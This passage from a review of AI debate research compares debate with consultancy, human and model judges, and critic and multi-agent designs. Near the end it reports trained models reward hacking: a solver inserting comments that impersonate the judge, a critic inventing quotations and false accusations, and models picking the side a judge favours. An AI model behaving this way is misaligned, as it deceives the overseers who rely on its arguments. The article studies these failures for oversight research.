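Debate differs from consultancy in that the judge hears a case for each answer, reads the two cases side by side, and sees each debater attack the other's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used two extra baselines to separate the effects of these differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer in a separate session, and a program averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote, so they can't rebut each other as debaters can.

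The judge again answered questions about hidden stories, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as debater and consultant. Averaged over stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Double consultancy, which has no rebuttal, therefore achieved seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant. The other two points may not come from rebuttal either, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent, so the two groups may have learned to write different opening cases.

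Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three turns to one, and Elasky and colleagues found none from removing rebuttals when a critic was free to agree with the proposed answer.

Debate between assigned opponents can thus help a judge even if lies are not especially easy to refute. It may be enough that the judge sees the evidence for both answers and that the right answer tends to have more. These models may also have been bad at rebuttal, as GPT-4 was in the debates of Michael and colleagues. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a rebuttal round helped when they trained a model against a particularly weak judge, although their critic was not assigned an answer.

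After Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater to win, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words and judge accuracy rose by four points. Training a consultant to persuade produced no such improvement. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already been quoted in its first.

### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease before and after talking to GPT-4o. In debates, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both copies could cite reference sources, and the judge could question both.

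Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and mainstream judges, while consultancy lowered it by about seven points among mainstream judges and raised it by five among sceptics. Debate therefore finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not significant.

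Among mainstream judges, debate's advantage came entirely from preventing switches from the right answer to the wrong one. These occurred in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates, while judges switched from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions under either procedure. A lone consultant was persuasive whichever side it argued. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges from either group who had started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time. Having an opponent present seems to have protected judges from bad arguments without making them more receptive to good ones.

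*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested weaker beliefs with much stronger debaters. Its 100 pairs of statements covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human judgments came from five experiments, and each participant read only one debate or consultancy.

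Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone (*p* = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their confidence still rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 after debate.

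The improvement after debate looks real, but it does not make these judges reliable. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because about half of them held a false general belief that made the false statement attractive. Guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50% as their final one about 18% of the time. Their final accuracy was also not significantly higher than that of the consultancy group, which had started ten points higher. The better evidence for debate is that 19 answers changed from wrong to right, while 4 changed from right to wrong.

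Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered about the debated statement itself. They may have learned something general from the debate, but their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

### The same debates before model judges

The researchers also had weaker models judge these debates. The models usually started with the right answer, which left little to correct, so in a second version the prompt gave half the judges a true general belief and the other half a false one. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after correction.

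| Judge accuracy before and after debate (%) | No belief supplied | Belief supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

No judge improved significantly in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point loss after debate was not significant (*p* = 0.068), but its eight-point loss after consultancy was. The three small open-weight models did worst. Without a supplied belief, all three became less accurate after debate, and the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

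Most of the larger models were still far more accurate than people, both before and after the debate. Debate did little to improve their accuracy and sometimes led them to abandon correct answers.

### Do several judges do better than one?

Human judges were most accurate when their verdicts were pooled. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate separately, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, only two more correct groups. Both voting methods were significantly more accurate after debate than the verdicts before it.

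Discussing the question with other people did not improve accuracy. Among participants who discussed it in small groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, though they had become more confident. When one person discussed the question with two models instead, accuracy rose by less than three points, which was not significant.

Discussion can lower accuracy in panels of model judges whose beliefs are supplied in their prompts, because judges in the minority sometimes give up right answers. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Without the consensus rule, minority judges still changed their answers more often than the others, and they were more likely to give up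 a right answer than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). Voting avoided this problem but did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three.

Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% after debate to 64.3%. Half of that gain made up for the three points they had lost during the debate, a loss that was not significant. The judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement.

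### Why people gained and models often did not

The judge's lack of information explains most of the pattern. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which used the same debaters and judges throughout, debate clearly and consistently outperformed the unaided judge only when the article was hidden from the judge. The people in the 2026 experiments were in a similar position, even without a hidden article, because they knew little about the topics and Claude Opus 4.5 could provide a lot of information about them. The larger model judges had probably already been trained on most of the facts. A judge must also be able to use the information it receives. The debates contained plenty of information that Gemma 3 lacked, but it judged less accurately with them than without them.

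Prior beliefs seem to matter less, at least for human judges. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, sceptics and mainstream judges gained equally. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief, a larger rise than among those with a true one, although neither change was significant on its own.

When the judges were given false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures probably do not measure belief. The prompt told each judge to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the models may have differed in which instruction they prioritized.

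The third explanation is the gap in ability between judge and debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tentatively suggests that debate works best when the gap is moderate. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to learn much from them, and the small models were too weak to assess their arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since both their weakest judge and the one that matched the debaters lost accuracy when nothing was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Human judges are harder to explain this way, because they gained the most even though they were presumably furthest behind the debaters.

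One possible explanation is that judging a debate is a separate skill, which people have and many models lack. Kenton and colleagues suspect this, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to weigh two opposing cases. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. After they trained it on people's verdicts, it judged both debates and consultancies more accurately. That judge could not read the stories it was asked about, a setting where debate already helps. If lack of practice is the problem, the same training should also help model judges that can see everything the debaters see.

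## What happens when a debater must defend an answer it thinks is wrong?

If both debaters are copies of one model, assigning them opposite answers usually forces one of them to argue against its own view. Models seem to be less persuasive when they do this, so these experiments may make wrong answers look easier to catch than they would be if the debater were sincerely mistaken. Some designs avoid this by letting debaters choose a side, agree with each other or concede points. However, training a debater to win can still lead it to argue against its own view, even when its prompt doesn't require it to.

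### False answers and disbelieved answers

Debate experiments usually treat a debater as lying if it defends the answer the dataset marks as wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a lie also requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. In the guardianship question from Japanese law, a model that overlooks the exemption for daily necessities believes the answer is Yes. It therefore defends a false answer sincerely if it is told to argue for Yes, and defends a true answer it disbelieves if it is told to argue for No. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives when asked directly, ideally one it repeats when the question is reworded.

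A capable model assigned a false answer usually thinks that answer is wrong. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 on its own chose the right answer to 88% of the questions about articles hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images. So when it had to defend the wrong answer to a text question with nothing hidden, it was arguing against its own view about 84% of the time. The other 16% of cases matter more for oversight, because the model would have given the wrong answer without being told to.

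### How assigned sides distort consultancy

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the right answer, *b* its accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one, and *p* the share of sessions in which the consultant argues for the right one. The judge's overall accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{judge}} = pa + (1-p)b$$

When experimenters assign the consultant's side, the consultant argues for the correct answer 50% of the time. Suppose the judge decides correctly in 90% of the cases where the consultant argues for the correct answer and in 40% of the cases where it argues for a wrong one. The judge's overall accuracy would be 65%. If the consultant chose its own side and was right 84% of the time, the same judge's accuracy would be 82%. A debate procedure with 75% accuracy would score higher than the first consultancy and lower than the second, although the judge is equally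 easy to mislead in both.

Michael and colleagues chose the even split to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. The split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Beating this baseline shows that debate protects a judge from an unreliable adviser, but not that debate is better than listening to a model that is usually right.

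Assigning sides can also make consultancy look better than it should, because *b* goes up if a model argues badly for answers it rejects. This may be why judges in the study by Michael and colleagues did better with dishonest GPT-4 consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%). Michael and colleagues add that an honest consultant may never fully remove the judge's doubts. The gap could also be chance, since it comes to about five verdicts in only 76 sessions. Michael and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, suspect that developers' training for honesty made the models they tested worse at defending false answers. A model without that training might mislead judges more often.

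### When the consultant picks the wrong answer itself

To study what happens when models choose their sides, Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from sessions in which sides were assigned. For "open consultancy", they kept only the sessions in which the consultant was assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. For "open debate", they identified the debater defending the model's own answer, while its opponent still had to defend the other answer.

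When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges were about as accurate whether it had chosen that answer (open consultancy) or been assigned it (assigned consultancy). When it argued for the wrong answer, judges did worse if it had chosen the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average, so judges struggle with them too. The consultant may also have argued more convincingly for wrong answers it had chosen. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but knowing how accurate judges were on the same questions without a consultant would help.

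Either explanation is a problem for training. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong, so rewarding a model for convincing them would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Those gains did not raise overall accuracy. When a model chooses correctly 84% of the time, losing one point on its right choices cancels a gain of 5.25 points on its wrong ones. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy, and weaker judges did worse with debate. When the article was hidden, open consultancy was more accurate. Open debate is therefore useful mainly if approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue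 that this is true in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of a debater's beliefs with questions that have no agreed answer. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. In one, a teacher sees a struggling student cheat on an exam and must decide whether to ignore it. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. The models then debated one another on these questions, each arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

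| Share of debates won (%) | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude Sonnet 4 | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69 | 61 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | – | 63 |
| GPT-4o | – | 44 | 56 |

These win rates compare the models with one another and average over both sides, so they do not show the effect of belief. To measure that, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two players, one arguing for the model's own view and one against it. They gave each player an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If two players have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

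$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. In debates where the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, o3 was rated about 100 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 overall. The two were almost level when each defended its own view, but Claude fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against that view. Lone consultants also won more often when they argued for their own view, whether or not they had chosen the side.

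The judge's own opinions may explain much of this. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Language models probably share many moral views, such as that a judge should refuse a bribe, so a debater arguing for its own view would usually be arguing for the judge's view too. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this advantage. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

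The researchers also had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that the same debater model had made on the same question, without telling it which argument matched the debater's own view. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues note that people find lying mentally demanding and often tell more elaborate stories when they lie, but the researchers doubt that the comparison carries over to models. The result also fits the idea that the judge's opinions decided many debates, since a debater arguing against those opinions might have to argue more thoroughly and still lose.

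A model allowed to choose its side may pick the one it expects the judge to like, even if it believes the other. Carro and colleagues told models about a judge whose opinions conflicted with theirs, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when the judge was not described. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using the model's direct answer to the question as its choice of side.

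### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, one debater must still oppose the answer the other chose. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in proposer-critic debate. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree before either writes a speech. Both then write two rounds of speeches without changing position. The judge reads the solution and the speeches and labels the solution correct or incorrect. Both debaters can win, so the critic has no built-in reason to attack a correct solution. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither procedure requires a debater to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so consultancy no longer has the handicap described above.

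The May 2026 study used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which weights the "correct" and "incorrect" labels equally. It also shows, based on a review of the transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

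| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
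| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the three successful pairings from the other two. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge that sees only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so the judge had little to gain from the critic.

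The other condition is that the judge tests the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise them instead. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in 2024 when they examined twelve wrong verdicts on logic puzzles. In eleven, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so the study cannot show whether each is necessary. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference just as well. Debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for a critic to succeed.

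In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. Their macro-F1 scores were within three points of the critic's. A judge that only matches the critic presumably still offers some protection if the critic is dishonest, but this experiment did not test that. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented objections.

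Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening speeches gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94–99% of the time, so a single critique is probably enough for labelling solutions. However, the main comparison is between a critic that is free to agree and no critic at all, so it's still unclear whether that freedom makes a critic more useful than one that must always object.

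### What training does to the critic

Even when a critic is allowed to agree with a solution, training that rewards it for winning may teach it not to. In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, a weaker model that they did not train (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

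One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws. Another instructed it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, the two versions behaved the same. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and it looked for minor ambiguities to criticize. This happened because a critic that confirms a correct solution and convinces the judge gets no reward, while one that wins two of the eight votes gets 0.25. The reward effectively assigns the critic a stance, regardless of its prompt.

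This adversarial critic was still useful. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, it began to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a problem called reward hacking. The solver inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, because the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate and devoted only half of each training batch to the solver.

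The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce such exploitation by default. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

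The researchers tried to reward the critic for honesty by using the true answers to check whether it led the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, so the difficulty seems to lie in persuading the judge. In early experiments, allowing a draw between solver and critic worked no better than training without a critic.

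In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give a wrong final answer. At first it made unexplained leaps in its reasoning and sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with the ordinary prompt. This suggests that right answers were easier to defend, even before a fallible judge. But critics told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, so they did not gain a similar advantage from honesty.

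### Assigned sides with room to concede

A debater can also keep its assigned side and concede individual points. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) assign each debater an answer to defend but describe its task as "collaborative truth-seeking". The debater must test both answers, state its opponent's strongest correct point, and either accept that point or explain its limits. It must also name a possible weakness in its own argument and report its confidence before a judge decides.

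The paper offers a mathematical argument for this design. In a competitive debate, there is always a possible equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither debater gains by changing, in which the debaters' messages tell the judge nothing. Let *Y* be the right answer, *J* the judge's verdict and *e* the equilibrium that the debaters reach. Chen and colleagues compare the error rates

$$V_{\text{comp}} = \min_J \max_e P(J \neq Y), \qquad V_{\text{coll}} = \min_J \min_e P(J \neq Y)$$

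and prove that the collaborative rate is never higher. But the competitive formula takes the worst equilibrium for the judge, while the collaborative formula takes the best, so the comparison favours collaboration from the start. The proof also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, and a prompt cannot guarantee that. It shows that competition alone does not ensure informative arguments, which is a weaker conclusion.

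The main experiments asked models to find errors in responses by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues scored them with F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that really contain errors, with recall *R*, the share of faulty responses that the procedure flags. F2 gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The table shows averages over ten runs, multiplied by 100. In the two designs with a judge, the first debater's model also served as the judge. In the consensus design, the debaters revised their answers towards agreement.

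| Debaters | Concession allowed | Competitive | Consensus | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 79.4 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 79.8 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 |

Allowing concessions raised the F2 score by 12 to 37 points over competitive debate. The advantage over consensus and the better model alone was much smaller, and with one pair of models the single model did better. A high F2 is also easy to reach on this data because about 62% of the responses contained errors. A program that flagged every response would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, which gives an F2 of about 89, higher than any average in the table. Competitive debate scored badly largely because it led judges to miss errors, which F2 penalises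 heavily. These results are therefore good evidence that the competitive prompts did harm, but weak evidence that the alternative finds errors well.

The two designs also differed in which responses the models debated. In the version with concessions, they debated only when they initially disagreed, so each could defend the answer it already held. In the competitive version, they debated every response, so when they agreed, one had to argue against its own view. Limiting competitive debate to initial disagreements improved its score. It still did worse than the version with concessions, even when the models in that version debated every response, so the freedom to concede seems to help in its own right.

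Longer competitive debates especially reduced accuracy on school word problems, which the models could mostly solve alone. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B and compared designs that used the same number of model calls. With four calls, competitive debate scored 88.4%, close to Qwen's 90.4% alone. With sixteen calls, competitive debate fell to 56.4%, while Qwen alone scored 90.8% and debate with concessions scored 90.6%.

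## Does appointing an opponent improve the answers of a group of models?

When several models answer a question together, a designer can tell one of them to disagree. This opponent may raise a correct answer the group would have missed, or lead the group to abandon a correct one. It may also make the group stricter, so that it rejects more answers, both right and wrong. The net effect seems to depend mostly on how often the first answer is wrong and which mistakes the scoring penalises.

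### Opposing a confident first answer

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) used an appointed opponent to counter "Degeneration-of-Thought", the tendency of a confident model to repeat its answer when asked to reflect. An affirmative debater answers first. The negative debater is told in its prompt that it disagrees, and must give its own answer and reasons. A judge reads each round and ends the debate once it judges an answer correct. If it hasn't done so after three rounds, it must extract an answer from the debate. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo played all three roles.

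One test question asked for the average speed of a walker who climbs a hill at 1 m/s and descends it at 3 m/s. The affirmative debater gave the intuitive answer of 2 m/s, the mean of the two speeds. The opponent objected that the answer depended on the distance. This objection was wrong, but it led the affirmative debater to point out that the distance is the same both ways, and the opponent used this to reach the correct answer of 1.5 m/s.

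On 200 trick questions like this one, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 26.0% of the time with a single answer, 27.5% after reflecting on its answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. Debate got 15 more questions right than self-consistency. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. On five ordinary tests of arithmetic and reasoning, debate beat a single answer by 1.6 to 8.8 points, but those comparisons did not include self-consistency.

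The researchers also tested translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences, where a literal reading can give "eat up an enemy division" instead of "destroy an enemy division". On a 100-point scale of dissimilarity, a model's revision of its own translation scored 19.3 against its first version, and an opponent's translation scored 49.7. Adding an opponent therefore produced a wider range of translations, but the share with this kind of error changed much less, from 29.0% after self-reflection to 24.8% after debate.

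Both tests consist of questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong, which favours appointing an opponent. By the formula for corrective and harmful flips, a debate that starts at 26% accuracy helps if its correction rate is more than about 0.35 times its spoiling rate. At 90%, the correction rate would have to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. The judge also tended to side with the opponent. When GPT-4 played every part, the judge chose the negative debater's answer 124 times and the affirmative debater's 67 times, with nine ties. The paper attributes part of the improvement to this preference, but the same preference would lower accuracy on questions that the first debater usually gets right.

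Even on the translation task, more opposition sometimes made the answers worse. The researchers compared four instructions, ranging from full consensus on every point to disagreement on every point. The default instruction said only that it was "not necessary to fully agree with each other's perspectives". When told to disagree on every point, the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time and translated less well than under a milder instruction. The researchers suspect that the debaters began arguing to win. Forcing debates to continue after the judge would have stopped them also made translations worse. Later designers have treated how often the opponent agrees as an adjustable setting.

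### An advocate for every candidate

An opponent who reacts to the first answer may still propose another wrong one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, gave each candidate answer its own advocate. Their method, CFMAD, has four steps:

1. A program lists the candidate answers, either from the question's options or by sampling the model several times.
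2. For each candidate, a copy of the model must explain why that answer is correct.
3. A critic tries to persuade each advocate that its answer is wrong, and the advocate replies.
4. A judge reads all the exchanges and picks an answer.

The critic has to attack every candidate answer, including the correct one, whereas the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were free to agree.

The aim was to stop the model from settling on an answer too early. In three of the four existing methods that Fang and colleagues examined, more than half of the final errors were on questions where the model had given or kept the same wrong answer from the start. For self-consistency with seven samples, the figure was about 40%. More sampling cannot easily fix such errors, because the right answer rarely appears.

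The researchers then replaced the critic with other procedures to find out which part of the design mattered. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on 300 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and CommonsenseQA (common sense).

| Accuracy (%) | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 78.3 | 74.7 |
| Vote over seven answers | 80.7 | 77.3 |
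| Ordinary debate without advocates | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Advocates, then the judge | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Advocates, self-reflection, then the judge | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Advocates, ordinary debate, then the judge | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Advocates, critics, then the judge (CFMAD) | 82.7 | 79.3 |

Making the model argue for every candidate answer did not help by itself. A judge that read only the advocates' cases was about as accurate as the model answering once. GPT-3.5-Turbo can write a plausible case for a wrong answer, so the judge had more options but no better way to choose among them. Adding critics raised accuracy by 6.3 and 4.3 points (19 and 13 questions), while adding an ordinary debate lowered it, by nearly nine points on CosmosQA.

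The critics' attacks were useful because they worked slightly better on wrong answers. On yes-or-no fact-checking questions, advocates for the wrong answer conceded to the critic in just over 34% of cases, compared with about 24% for advocates of the right answer, although all of them had been instructed to hold their position. When the two sides ended in agreement, they were right only about six times in ten. When they still disagreed, the judge chose correctly twice as often as incorrectly.

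Accuracy fell when Fang and colleagues added more rounds or more advocates for wrong answers, and two candidates were enough for good results. The complete method beat the vote over seven answers by two points on each test in the table, which is six questions out of 300, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens on CommonsenseQA. Its lead was larger on the fact-checking questions, at three to four points of macro-F1. The critics clearly help this design, but there is only weak evidence that the whole design is better than sampling more answers.

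### Opposite opening statements

An opponent can also start on one side and be free to switch. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to check whether summaries are faithful, meaning that the source document supports everything in them. Language models tend to approve fluent summaries and overlook their errors, but they can often explain an error once told that the summary contains one.

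In this method, called MADISSE, four copies of a model receive a discussion that appears to have already begun, in which two of them have labeled the summary faithful and two unfaithful. Each copy then gives its own verdict with reasons and can change sides immediately. The debate ends when all four agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, several more copies read the arguments and vote.

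The study ran the same debate with and without the invented opening statements, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stances. The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B on four sets of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the group approved and the share of unfaithful ones that it flagged.

| No stances → opposite stances | Unfaithful summaries missed (%) | Faithful summaries flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Separation *d*′ |
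|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank (council meetings) | 58.2 → 26.5 | 3.6 → 25.0 | 69.1 → 75.1 | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| MediaSum (interviews) | 72.4 → 50.9 | 1.3 → 16.0 | 63.1 → 66.6 | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| CNN (news) | 78.9 → 56.1 | 1.0 → 4.6 | 60.3 → 66.9 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| XSum (news) | 49.8 → 25.3 | 9.8 → 30.9 | 70.2 → 75.1 | 1.3 → 1.2 |

Without stances, debate was barely better than self-consistency, and on CNN it was worse. With stances, balanced accuracy rose by 3.5 to 6.6 points. (The gain on XSum may be smaller, since the error rates in the table imply a balanced accuracy of 71.9%, not 75.1%.)

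The stances did not reduce the number of wrong verdicts, however. Converting the error rates into counts gives 363 wrong verdicts on 1,648 summaries both with and without stances. With stances, the groups missed 136 fewer unfaithful summaries but wrongly flagged 136 more faithful ones. Balanced accuracy still rose because unfaithful summaries were the minority, and the measure gives each of them more weight.

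This pattern suggests that the stances mainly made the group more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, has a measure that separates suspicion from skill. If *H* is the share of unfaithful summaries that the group flags and *F* the share of faithful ones that it flags, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An evaluator that simply becomes more suspicious raises both *H* and *F*, and *d*′ stays the same. An evaluator that gets better at telling good summaries from bad raises *d*′. As the last column of the table shows, the stances did not raise *d*′ on any of the four sets. The measure assumes bell-shaped distributions, and the values without stances are imprecise because they rest on very few false alarms (two on MediaSum). Still,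 nothing in these figures suggests that the groups became better at telling the two kinds of summary apart.

Changing the mix of opening statements gives more direct evidence. In groups of five on MediaSum, with three opening statements for "faithful" and two for "unfaithful", the procedure flagged 4.0% of the faithful summaries and missed 71.6% of the unfaithful ones. When one "faithful" statement was switched to "unfaithful", it flagged 23.3% and missed 37.1%.

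A user may want a more suspicious group, for example when checking summaries of medical records. But telling a single evaluator to be more suspicious might achieve the same thing with much less computation, and the study's baselines did not include such an evaluator. Running three separate debates instead of one and pooling the votes halved the false alarm rate on MeetingBank, to about 12%, while missing only slightly more errors.

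### Summaries with two correct readings

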